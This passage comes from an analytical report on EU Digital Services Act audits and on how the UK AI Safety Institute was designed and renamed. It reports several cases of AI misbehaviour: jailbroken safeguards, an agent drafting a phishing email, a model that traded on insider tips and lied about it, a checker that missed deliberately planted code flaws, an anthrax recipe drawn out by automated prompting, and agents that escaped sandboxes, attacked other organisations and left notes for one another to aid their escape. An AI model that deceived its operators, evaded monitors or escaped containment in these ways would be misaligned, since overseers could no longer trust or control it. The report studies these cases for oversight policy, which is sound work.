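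Companies did worst on duties that are easy to check. According to KPMG's comparison, auditors reached a negative conclusion for 36% of providers on whether they handled reports of illegal content promptly and fairly, and for 36% on whether they published the required numbers on disputes and suspended users. Scott noted that Facebook and Instagram had not accurately reported how many accounts they suspended for illegal content. TikTok had not explained clearly how users could change its recommendations. Apple had been slow to remove apps from its store when their developers failed verification.

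The results on systemic risk looked much better. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports for their conclusions on Articles 34 and 35. Only X received a negative one. For AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, the auditors declined to judge the main duties, and most of the remaining conclusions were positive or positive with comments. The recommendations were mostly about procedure. For example, KPMG advised AliExpress, Deloitte advised Booking.com and EY advised Google Search to write clearer policies on when a new feature needs its own risk assessment, but none of the three auditors said that a particular feature should have had one.

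### X's first audit

The audit of X shows that a more willing auditor could find more problems, though the results could still be uneven. FTI carried out the audit with a team of ten from 17 March to 26 August 2024, covering the year to 23 August. The published report, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)*, gives negative conclusions on nine of about 80 duties and no conclusion on two.

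FTI faulted X on these points, among others:

- X had no established process for spotting designs that manipulate users.
- It relied on users to give their true age and had too few safeguards for children.
- It did not explain clearly which factors determine what its recommendation systems show.
- It had not assessed the risks of each recommendation system, and did not measure whether its measures against risks worked.

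Under its policy of "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had treated the policy only as a way of reducing risk. FTI objected that the policy could also create risk, since the posts stay on the site, and that X should have assessed both effects. According to Albert, X also claimed to have written a separate assessment of risks from its use of data but could not produce it.

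Much of the evidence came from X itself. For the duties on contact points, FTI listed public information, written statements, written answers to questions, internal documents and interviews as evidence. It also tested the site by posing as a user in Germany or France. An auditor who clicked "contact us" reached the form for law enforcement only by clicking the same button again on the next page. FTI also noted that X's claims of commercial or legal privilege had reduced the evidence it could collect in some areas.

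Several of the favourable conclusions are weaker than they look. FTI gave a positive conclusion on data access for vetted researchers, but nobody had yet made a request, so it could judge only X's written procedure. It also gave a positive conclusion with comments on the act's requirement that platforms enforce their rules objectively, even though it found that X appeared to treat accounts with many followers or "verified" status differently from others. The Commission's rules reserve comments for matters that do not affect compliance. FTI accepted X's figure that about 3% of its users are minors, while criticising X for having no reliable way to establish users' ages. The conclusion based on that figure depended on whether minors made up most of the users, so the figure would have to be very wrong to change it.

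FTI's report also contains errors. In its summary, FTI states that X does not keep the documents behind its risk assessments for three years, as the act requires, but the table of results gives "no conclusion" on this duty. The table also has two entries for the duty to confirm receipt of a report, one negative and one positive, apparently because someone copied the wrong text. FTI wrote its own definition of reasonable assurance, "absent any other definition", although the Commission's rules contain one.

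Even so, FTI made recommendations on Articles 34 and 35 that X declined to implement. X argued that the Commission was still investigating it, that the scope of these duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might eventually disagree with FTI.

### Why the other auditors judged less

The European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms that includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, had advised auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on a duty that the Commission was already investigating. Holznagel found in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that EY had skipped 14 duties for Facebook on these grounds and KPMG had skipped six for TikTok. EY argued that it could not be confident enough to form an opinion because the Commission's investigation might turn up significant evidence against Facebook. Albert suspects another motive, fear of liability if the Commission later contradicts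 the auditor.

The auditors have a point, since they have to be highly confident and an open investigation is a sign that contrary evidence may exist. But EY stated that Facebook had cooperated fully, so EY had everything the company could give it. Holznagel, a lawyer, argued that nothing in Article 37 allows auditors to skip a duty because of an investigation. The Commission's rules also weigh against skipping it, because they require an auditor with reasonable doubts to do more testing. If investigations last for years, the duties most likely to have been violated go unaudited during that time.

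The auditors were also reluctant to interpret the law. EY's contract with Meta, which owns Facebook, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Holznagel found no place in the Facebook audit where EY said what a duty required beyond repeating the act or Meta's definition. He thought this had consequences for how EY audited the rule that very large platforms must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling. Campaigners had complained that on Facebook and Instagram a user's choice of that feed did not last, but EY did not mention the problem, perhaps because it had not asked what a genuine choice would require.

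Compact in effect replies for the profession that the act leaves companies to define terms such as "easy to access", that the audit rules arrived late, and that guidance and court cases will settle the ambiguities. The rules do tie auditors' criteria to the company's benchmarks, so the Commission shares the blame. Holznagel answered that benchmarks can set a measure, such as a number of hours, but cannot replace interpretation of the law. He welcomed possible disagreement among auditors because competing interpretations would help regulators and courts reach a better one. That seems right in the long run, although a company has reason to complain if its result depends on which audit firm it hired.

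Auditors did little testing. To check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content, EY said it inspected a submission and noted that a confirmation went out. Holznagel contrasted this with an evaluation under an earlier German law, in which testers sent platforms a large number of reports and measured what happened. EY, KPMG and Deloitte also stated that they gave no assurance on the design, operation and monitoring of algorithmic systems. EY explained that algorithms may not work as intended and may contain their programmers' biases. Holznagel pointed out that these are reasons to examine an algorithm. The act had given auditors access to do so.

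EY inspected how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk in its risk assessment, but it is unclear whether EY questioned the scores. This kind of check can confirm that a company followed its procedure without showing whether the company found the right risks. The best defence of the audits is that they made companies reveal their benchmarks. Facebook, for example, counts a user as "frequently" posting illegal content after seven violations in a year, and then blocks the account in the country concerned for 24 hours.

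### The second round, 2025

The second set of reports came out in late November and early December 2025. KPMG analysed 23, including those of four companies that published an audit for the first time. Temu and XNXX, which the Commission had designated in 2024, had not published an audit by December. Nineteen reports had a negative overall opinion. The pornography site Stripchat received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

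KPMG described a steady improvement, with negative conclusions on single duties falling from 11% to 6%. The changes differed widely by duty:

| Duty | Negative, 2024 | Negative, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Promptly telling people who report content what the platform decided and how to appeal | 15% | 43% |
| Giving priority to reports from approved "trusted flaggers" | 0% | 23% |
| Handling reports of illegal content promptly and fairly | 36% | 14% |
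| Avoiding manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Offering a feed that does not rely on profiling | 22% | 0% |

Some of the improvement may come from how KPMG calculates its overall percentages, which cover only the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion. A company that failed eight of its 80 duties would have a failure rate of 10%. If the Commission then investigated those eight and the auditor stopped judging them, the company would fail none of the remaining 72, and its rate would drop to 0% although it had changed nothing. In the second round, auditors could not reach a conclusion on the central risk duties (Articles 34(1), 34(2) and 35(1)) for 17% or 18% of providers.

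Something like this happened at X. After rejecting FTI's recommendations, X hired BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. X went from nine negative conclusions to none. BDO still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations; for the same reason, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion. Among the original 19, only X and AliExpress changed auditors. Companies are free to change auditors, and some other EU audit rules require rotation, but the episode shows that a company can replace an inconvenient auditor, which it cannot do with an official inspector.

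Wikipedia's results moved in the opposite direction, from no negative conclusions in the first round to the highest share of negative conclusions of any provider in the second. Part of the increase may come from KPMG's method, because Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the act and KPMG counted that conclusion for every duty within the article.

The companies' risk assessments may have changed less than their audit results. The campaign group Liberties compared the two sets of assessments and found no meaningful change in how platforms described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. National regulators and the Commission published their first joint report on systemic risks on 18 November 2025, according to *First report of the Digital Services Council on systemic risks* by UKE, Poland's communications regulator. Auditors may draw on such reports, which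 could give them a standard that does not come from the company. A third audit cycle covers 2025 to 2026 and adds the EU's code on disinformation, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. If it follows the timetable of the earlier rounds, its reports will appear in late November 2026.

### What the Commission found for itself

By KPMG's count, the Commission had sent 58 requests for information under the act by January 2026, and 15 had led to investigations. Risk assessment and mitigation were the most common subject. One investigation had ended in a fine of €120 million, which the Commission imposed on X on 5 December 2025 for three violations. FTI had examined the same duties, so its results can be compared with the Commission's.

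The Commission found that X deceived users with its blue checkmark, which had once marked accounts whose identity the company had verified but which anyone could now buy. FTI had also reached a negative conclusion on deceptive design, but in its summary it criticised X's lack of a process for detecting such designs and did not mention the checkmark. The Commission found that X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to use. FTI had judged the archive compliant, though it commented that the search function was poor. The Commission also found that X obstructed researchers seeking access to public data. FTI had reached a positive conclusion on X's duty to provide this access, even though in July 2024, during the audit, the Commission had already accused X of violating it.

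The auditor that examined X most critically missed or excused two of the three violations for which the Commission fined the company. A few interviews with researchers who had tried to get data might have raised doubts about researcher access. The comparison also supports the auditors' fear that the Commission would contradict them, although FTI seems not to have been penalized for it. Albert notes that the Commission bases its decisions on its own legal findings and uses audits only as part of the background when it assesses compliance.

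The Commission's inquiry into X's recommendation software came closer to the kind of inspection the Ada Lovelace Institute had imagined. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents on the software and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve documents on future changes until the end of the year. It also asked for access to some of X's programming interfaces so that its staff could study moderation and the spread of posts directly. They could then compare what X's engineers had written with what the system did, which neither FTI nor an outside researcher had been able to do.

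This method is slow, however. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023. When it imposed the fine in December 2025, it still had not decided whether X's handling of systemic risks broke the law. Albert attributes the delay partly to the rules' complexity and partly to possible retaliation from the Trump administration, which regards European action against American platforms as censorship.

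## How the UK AI Safety Institute was designed in 2023

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) began as a scheme to help Britain build and use AI. On 24 April 2023, a month after proposing to leave AI largely to existing regulators, the British government set aside £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose system trained on vast amounts of text, images or other data. According to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the Taskforce would invest in infrastructure for these models and in their use by public services, and start its first pilots within six months. The government also wanted the models to be safe, chiefly so that businesses and the public would trust them enough to adopt them.

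### From adoption to risk

The priorities changed within eight weeks. On 18 June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the Taskforce's chair and made safety research a key focus before an international summit Britain would host later that year. AI companies had promised the Taskforce "early or priority access" to their models, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth reported directly to the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, and the technology secretary. He agreed to give up his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or safety tools for them.

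In September ministers renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, telling the UK Parliament that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating systems that could threaten public safety and global security. When the Taskforce became AISI in November, AISI took over only the research and testing, while DSIT kept the work on finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening Britain's own AI capabilities.

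### Staff and partners

When Hogarth arrived in June, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join. Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. In the first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) gave the total as 50 years, up from Rajkumar's three. The total reached 150 by the end of October and 168 by January 2024. It would presumably have excluded years spent auditing companies for the ICO.

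The Taskforce recruited mainly from universities and AI companies. Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, became research director, and David Krueger of Cambridge helped plan the research. Ollie Ilott, who had run the Prime Minister's domestic private office, became director. In October Jade Leung arrived from OpenAI, where she had led governance work, and Rumman Chowdhury joined to work on societal impacts.

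Chowdhury held her role only briefly. Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute*, his third progress report, that she and the Institute would find other ways to collaborate, partly so that she could continue her other projects. Krueger returned to academia. The report also introduced two new research directors: Geoffrey Irving, who had led a safety team at Google DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, who took over societal impacts.

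The advisory board named in September had seven members, none of whom held a post at a regulator. Three were national security officials, including the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano were AI researchers, Matt Clifford was the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, and Helen Stokes-Lampard was a family doctor who could speak about AI in medical practice.

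By 30 October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) had 11 partner organisations. They included ARC Evals (now METR), which tests whether AI systems can operate and copy themselves without human help; Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm; Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems; and the think tank RAND. The Collective Intelligence Project, which experiments with public participation in governing technology, seconded its two founders to develop social evaluations. The other partners were Advai, the Center for AI Safety, Faculty, Gryphon Scientific, OpenMined and Redwood Research.

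### The agreement at Bletchley

Sunak announced the Institute on 26 October. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) argued that companies should not be left "marking their own homework", since the only people testing AI for safety were those developing it. He said the Institute would examine all the risks, from bias and misinformation to a loss of human control. Costanza-Chock et al. had made much the same case for independent audits a year earlier.

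AISI launched on 2 November, the second day of the summit at Bletchley Park. That afternoon ten countries, the EU and the leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google with its subsidiary DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration on AI risk, but the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list it among the participants.

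The agreement contains no deadlines, duties or penalties. It gives governments a role in seeing that outsiders test models "developed within their countries", which was of limited use to Britain because most of the companies are American. A country where people only use a model keeps its existing responsibility to protect its citizens, and other governments would share test results with it where they could do so safely. Sunak acknowledged at the close of the summit that the arrangement was voluntary and that "binding requirements" would probably be needed, according to Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says*.

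The government was inconsistent about who was responsible for the safety of models. One UK government announcement presented the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe. In the founding paper, though, DSIT declined any responsibility for release decisions. A year later, in *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung described the companies as "ultimately responsible" for their models' safety. The government had taken on checking models, but developers alone still decided what to do about the results.

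### What the founding paper proposed

DSIT gave AISI three functions: testing advanced AI systems, researching how to make AI safer, and passing information between governments, companies, researchers and the public. The government promised to fund AISI at the Taskforce's 2024–25 level each year until the end of the decade, as long as AISI could show it still needed the money. AISI would also have priority access to new national supercomputers.

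The paper set out four areas for early tests:

- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, acquire weapons, or spread disinformation on a large scale.
- Societal impacts: psychological effects, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased output, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy.
- Safety and security: whether a determined attacker can break a system's safeguards or steal the model.
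- Loss of control: whether a system can deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people try to stop it.

DSIT's plans for societal impacts came closest to inspection. Some of this work would take place after a system's release, using data on how people used it and reports of what went wrong. DSIT also suggested that AISI might develop ways to find bias in training data and to verify that a system complied with British or foreign rules. AISI might help set up a way for academics and the public to report harms, which the DRCF had also suggested in 2022. It might also support a process for companies to disclose information to the bodies responsible for public safety, where no regulator already had one.

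DSIT offered these activities only as examples of what AISI might do. Had AISI taken on all of them, it could have served as a technical laboratory for regulators, but none appears among the plans it published in February 2024. The research programme it announced then aimed to draw out models' full abilities, explain how they work, and align them with human intentions.

### What the first tests could measure

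The February 2024 paper, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, narrowed the work on misuse to cyber-attacks and to chemical and biological risks. AISI did not have the capacity to test every new model, so it chose models by estimated risk, based partly on how much computing power the developer had used for training and how widely available the model would be. It described its work as "a secondary check" on the developers' own.

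AISI also published some results from the demonstrations it had shown at Bletchley:

- Faculty, an AI company, tried to get past models' safeguards. Simple prompts worked immediately in some cases, and more sophisticated methods took a couple of hours.
- ARC Evals had an AI agent try to steal a student volunteer's login details. It researched the student and drafted a convincing email, but failed to set up an account to send it from.
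- Apollo Research had a language model manage a fictional company's investments. Although the model had been told that insider trading was illegal, it traded on an illicit tip 70% of the time, and often lied about it afterwards.
- Redwood Research had one model write code containing deliberate security flaws and a weaker model check it. The checker missed the flaws about half the time.

AISI wrote that the purpose was to show a broad audience the state of the field, "not to present robust evaluations research". The 70% figure comes from a single invented scenario, so it cannot indicate how often such behaviour would occur in a real company.

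Uplift studies come closer to measuring harm, but they need many participants. Suppose AISI gives 100 novices a difficult task. Half may use only a search engine, and the other half may also use a model. Ten people in the first group succeed (20%) and 15 in the second (30%). The gap is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 50 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 points.

The 95% interval runs from about −7 to 27 points, so the testers could not say whether the model had helped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, they would need about 290 people in each group. Recruiting that many before each new model's release would be difficult.

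The cyber-attack project that AISI reported in February 2024 used a cheaper method. Experts at Trail of Bits divided an attack into tasks and scored the language models' performance against that of experts. They concluded that the models might help a novice with a limited number of tasks. But nobody in the project attempted the tasks without a model, so the conclusion about novices rests on the experts' judgement.

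### The design compared with the inspection proposals

The table compares AISI's first documents with three of the earlier proposals. The documents differ from the proposals on every point, most of all on access and on what happens after a bad result.

| | AISI, 2023–24 | Ada Lovelace Institute's proposals for Ofcom, 2020–21 | Algorithmic Accountability Act | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
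| Object | The most advanced models and their safeguards | A platform's policies, processes and outcomes | Software used in listed decisions, such as hiring | A platform's software, procedures and risks |
| Standard | None; scores compared with experts or other models | The law, once Parliament had passed it | A duty to assess harm and try to reduce it | The act, often through the company's own benchmarks |
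| Access | Developers' promises | Compulsory, with fines | Compulsory summaries to the FTC | Compulsory, with fines |
| Publication | Selected results | Data for outside auditors | A repository without test results | Audits and risk assessments, minus confidential parts |
| Consequence | Feedback to the developer | Enforcement by Ofcom | Enforcement by the FTC or states | Orders and fines |

AISI's remit covered more kinds of AI on paper than in practice. DSIT included narrow AI, built for a specific task, if it had a high potential for harm. This partly met an objection made to Sunak's speech a week earlier by an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, a London press office for scientists, who argued that more specialised AI was much more common and carried most of the same risks. But a program that scores CVs needs very little computing power to train, so AISI's way of choosing models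 would hardly ever pick one, even if the program unfairly rejected many applicants.

Participants in the Ada Lovelace Institute's workshop had wanted inspectors to examine the developer as an organisation, but AISI did not plan to do this either. Its tests could show that a safeguard failed, but not whether the company knew this and released the model anyway.

AISI had no standard that a model could fail. DSIT stated that AISI's evaluations were not a pass/fail test and set no conditions for release. In May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, 28 countries and other international partners agreed that models should not have certain dangerous capabilities without suitable safeguards. Six months later, Ilott and Leung were still working with governments and companies on specific thresholds. Until then, AISI could report that a model had improved at a dangerous task, but had no agreed point at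 which to call it too dangerous.

AISI depended on promises, but it was independent in other respects. The government funded it, so a developer could not replace it with a more lenient tester, as X could when it changed auditors. However, a developer could decline to be tested, an option X did not have. AISI also planned to borrow staff from AI companies, which would be hard to reconcile with the EU's ban on auditors who have recently sold related services to the company they audit. Borrowing staff was hard to avoid in 2023 because few people outside the companies had worked on the largest models.

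AISI came to publish somewhat more of its work. In May 2024 it released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and in November it began to release dozens of its tests, so outsiders could repeat some of its work. By then it had evaluated 16 models. Ilott and Leung explained that AISI could not publish all its results because they often contained sensitive material. That justifies withholding a test on biological weapons, but it is a poor reason to withhold one on bias. A platform's audit under the Digital Services Act at least gives the public a conclusion on each duty.

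A bad result can still lead to a fix, even though AISI has no penalties. When AISI published a report on trends in AI in December 2025, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the institute as working with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use a system, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. This is much faster than the Commission's case against X, which took two years to produce a fine, if the developer wants to fix the fault. AISI's documents describe no further steps if the developer does not.

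In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide assurance that AI systems were safe. It wanted AISI to have statutory powers and to work with the regulators for each sector to test systems in the settings where people use them. For example, when AISI tested career advice on fictional teenagers, it could only report the result, whereas a regulator could have asked a company selling a career-advice app to correct it.

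### Regulators and auditors in the documents

DSIT's founding paper does not name the DRCF or any of its four members, although these regulators had been working on how to audit algorithms since 2020. AISI's February 2024 paper and the first four progress reports do not name them either. DSIT mentioned regulators only in general terms, as one of the groups AISI would share its findings with, and promised that AISI's work would complement the approach in the March 2023 white paper.

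The founding paper does refer to some earlier work. Besides the Ada Lovelace Institute, DSIT named the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, as a source for the work on societal impacts. It cited its own collection of techniques for checking AI systems and proposed to work with the private firms that sell such checks. It also mentioned drawing on "best practices in auditing" to test safeguards against attack, rather than to check whether a company obeys the law.

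AISI's February 2024 paper cites one study that resembles the algorithm audits. Bianchi and colleagues had shown in 2023 that image generators reproduce and exaggerate stereotypes. AISI ran the same prompts through a larger number of newer models and kept the first 12 images from each. The newer models made better images, but the bias remained. When asked for a poor white person, some models still mostly produced images of people who were not white.

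The documents record no formal role for regulators in the design, though DSIT staff may have consulted them without recording it. No published procedure specified which regulator AISI should tell if it found that a chatbot gave biased advice or mishandled personal data.

### The American institute

The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute at the same summit. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* quotes Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo promising that the two institutes would work "in lockstep". She put more emphasis on safety standards than the British founding paper did, which suited an institute that the Commerce Department placed within NIST, its standards agency. NIST is not a regulator, and the American institute, like the British one, had no enforcement powers and relied on agreements with developers for access to models. The two governments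 signed a cooperation agreement in April 2024, and by November their institutes had run several joint tests.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous July, renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the Institute would also get a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected the Institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

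The same day, the government announced that the Institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", as GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported. Sunak had named bias as one of the Institute's subjects 16 months earlier. But Kyle insisted that the work "won't change", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. In a television interview reported by Brooksl for ITN, he explained that he wanted to be honest with the public about the Institute's actual work.

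The record partly supports Kyle. None of the test results AISI published in May 2024 concerned bias. AISI had already said in February 2024, when it described its experiment on career advice, that its work on societal impacts would concentrate on how AI affects people's minds and beliefs. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung still listed effects on society among the subjects of AISI's tests, but they emphasised "the gravest of risks".

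Even so, the announcement changed the Institute's remit. Under the 2023 paper, a member of Parliament could have asked why AISI had not followed up its experiment on career advice, but after February 2025 a minister could answer that bias was no longer its focus. The Independent reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about this change. The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), published by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, criticised another part of the change, a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. It warned that using frontier models in defence could threaten national security because the models are vulnerable to cyber-attack.

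In practice the renaming left bias in AI mainly to existing regulators, such as the ICO, which had excluded generative AI from its audits of recruitment software. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 frontier systems in fields including cyber-attacks, chemistry and biology.

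## Why the safety institutes were not built on inspection

When the British government founded AISI in 2023, it published no reason for leaving aside the inspection work that regulators and the Ada Lovelace Institute had done since 2020. Its officials knew of some of that work. DSIT's white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (March 2023) mentions the DRCF's discussion papers on auditing algorithms as an example of regulators working together. DSIT also explained there that the DRCF would not coordinate the government's plans for AI because the forum "was not created to support the delivery of all the functions" that ministers wanted. DSIT kept those functions, such as monitoring AI risks across the economy, inside government.

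Five explanations for why AISI was not built on inspection have some support: the nature of the models, the people who set up AISI and the risks they feared, the lack of a law, the short record of inspection, and the politics of the Bletchley summit. Several could be true at once. Few of the people involved have stated their reasons, so most of the links between these circumstances and AISI's design are inferences.

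### A model has no single use

An inspector who examines hiring software knows which law to apply, but the answer is less clear for a language model that one customer uses to sort CVs and another to write software. In the white paper, the government promised to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology, because a chatbot that summarises an article poses different risks from one that gives medical advice. It accepted that large language models were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit.

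The government also noted that a defect in a model could quickly affect every product built on it. Suppose a model tends to confuse two drugs, and companies build it into a hospital's note-taking software, a pharmacy's chatbot and an insurer's claims system. Three regulators could each find the fault in a different product, and none would be responsible for the model. A tester who examined the model itself might find the fault once, before any of the products went on sale, which is a good argument for a central body. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* (2023), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, welcomed the government's recognition that foundation models might need different rules from products made for one sector.

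An enforceable rule can apply to what a developer does, whatever its customers use the model for, so the argument does not explain AISI's lack of legal powers. Facebook has no single use either, and the Digital Services Act still requires it to study and reduce the risks it creates. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required American developers of systems more advanced than any then in existence to report their training runs and safety tests (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). The British white paper suggested that a law might one day require developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.

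Existing regulators also had some dealings with the developers. In August 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had revealed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other organisations, the ICO said that it had regular supervisory contact with both companies, according to ITPro's *Reports*. The main advocates of inspection had wanted general-purpose models covered from the start. Tech Monitor listed the Ada Lovelace Institute among the critics who complained that the white paper said too little about these models.

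The nature of the models explains AISI's methods better than its lack of powers does. A regulator can wait for evidence that a hiring tool has rejected women unfairly and then order a remedy. Waiting for evidence that a chatbot has helped someone make a weapon would be too dangerous, so someone has to test for that ability in advance. Complaints and past decisions, which are an inspector's usual evidence, will not reveal it.

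### The founders and the risks they feared

Another explanation is that the people who shaped AISI worried more about misuse and loss of control than about discrimination. In their history for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group close to the safety side, Ritchie and colleagues describe how British policy changed. Until 2022 official reports on AI dealt mainly with issues such as bias and transparency. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks of AI "far more mundane" than the popular fears.

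ChatGPT, released in November 2022, changed the discussion. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, published a call for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and Ian Hogarth signed it. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They discussed that risk with Sunak the same month and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced the summit, and the government put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce and shifted its focus to safety.

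If this explanation is right, the agenda should have reflected the backgrounds of the people involved, and it did. The order of events suggests, but does not show, that the meeting changed Sunak's mind. According to the Frontier AI Taskforce, its first researchers had experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and AI safety groups such as Redwood Research. By September 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff (Mint, *AI oversight*), who had come from AI safety organisations, universities and AI companies.

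Their backgrounds are weaker evidence than they look, however, because the decision to test frontier models may have come before the staff were hired. A government that had made that decision would have hired people who knew those models, whatever its ministers feared.

Ministers also heard from people outside the safety camp. The reviewers of the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), a discussion paper for the summit, included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, both future members of AISI's advisory board, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI. Officials therefore consulted more widely than their critics assumed, but the reviewers only commented on a draft, and their comments may not have changed anything. Computer Weekly reported that Sunak himself called extinction "not a risk that people need to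 be losing sleep over right now". He justified the summit's focus by how serious the consequences would be if it happened.

DSIT's own argument for building something new was that only governments can run tests that bear on national security, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge. This argument does not depend on anyone's views about superintelligence. It also fits AISI's focus on cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons better than fear of extinction does. It does not support work on bias, which requires no secret knowledge and for which Britain already had regulators.

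### Two research communities

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that about 83% of collaborations in AI safety and ethics research stayed within one field. They analysed 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language-processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, classing work on matters such as deceptive systems and existential risk as safety, and work on present harms and social bias as ethics.

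That figure needs a baseline, because some separation would occur by chance. If the two fields were equally large and researchers chose co-authors at random, half of all pairs would come from the same field. If one field had 90% of the researchers, the share would be

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, or 82%,

with no division at all. Roytburg and Miller's other result is therefore more useful. They found that researchers in the two fields were also further apart in the network of co-authors, and less likely to be connected through it at all.

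*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a study of 3,555 papers, reports that ethics researchers have long worked on injustice and on harms that have already occurred, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate what more capable systems might do. It also found several research problems common to both fields.

A team recruited from one side of this divide would know few people on the other, which may help explain why AISI's early papers hardly cite the work on algorithm audits. But the conference papers leave out most of the inspection tradition, because the Ada Lovelace Institute, the DRCF and the ICO publish reports and guidance, and few of their staff write for machine learning conferences. The studies show a split between two groups of academic researchers, and British regulators were probably distant from both.

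### Dangers that need new experts, and harms that have old ones

The founders' defenders can point to what the specialists have found. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a 2026 New York Times report published in the Indian Express, describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. AISI's testers also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours, and found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested.

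An ICO auditor could have demanded any document about personal data that these companies held, but could not have judged whether the recipe would work. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. No British regulator had staff who could have done that. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments, also made loss of control look less speculative than it had in 2023.

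The case for inspection rests on harms that are already happening. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights in September 2026, described software that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee credited the government with important steps on some risks, especially to national security, but found the law on these harms patchy and confused. It found that many regulators had some responsibility but none coordinated them.

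Those regulators say they lack money more than powers. According to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026), the budget of the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law, has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35% cut. AISI has about £66 million a year, by Mint's figures. The two bodies do different jobs, and testing large models is expensive, but the equality commission must cover every kind of discrimination by every employer and public body with about a quarter of AISI's budget. If ministers had given regulators a share of the money in 2023, inspection might have advanced beyond discussion papers.

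Regulators have also foreseen some new dangers. In March 2026 the DRCF warned that AI agents might secretly collude on a large scale, and in August GlobalCapital's *The UK needs better AI governance* presented this as a prediction of the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had disclosed that the company's agents left notes for one another to speed up their escape from a sandbox. GlobalCapital's article is an opinion piece and overstates the connection, because the DRCF had in mind agents that trade and negotiate in markets. The mechanism is similar, though, and the CMA had studied collusion between pricing programs years earlier.

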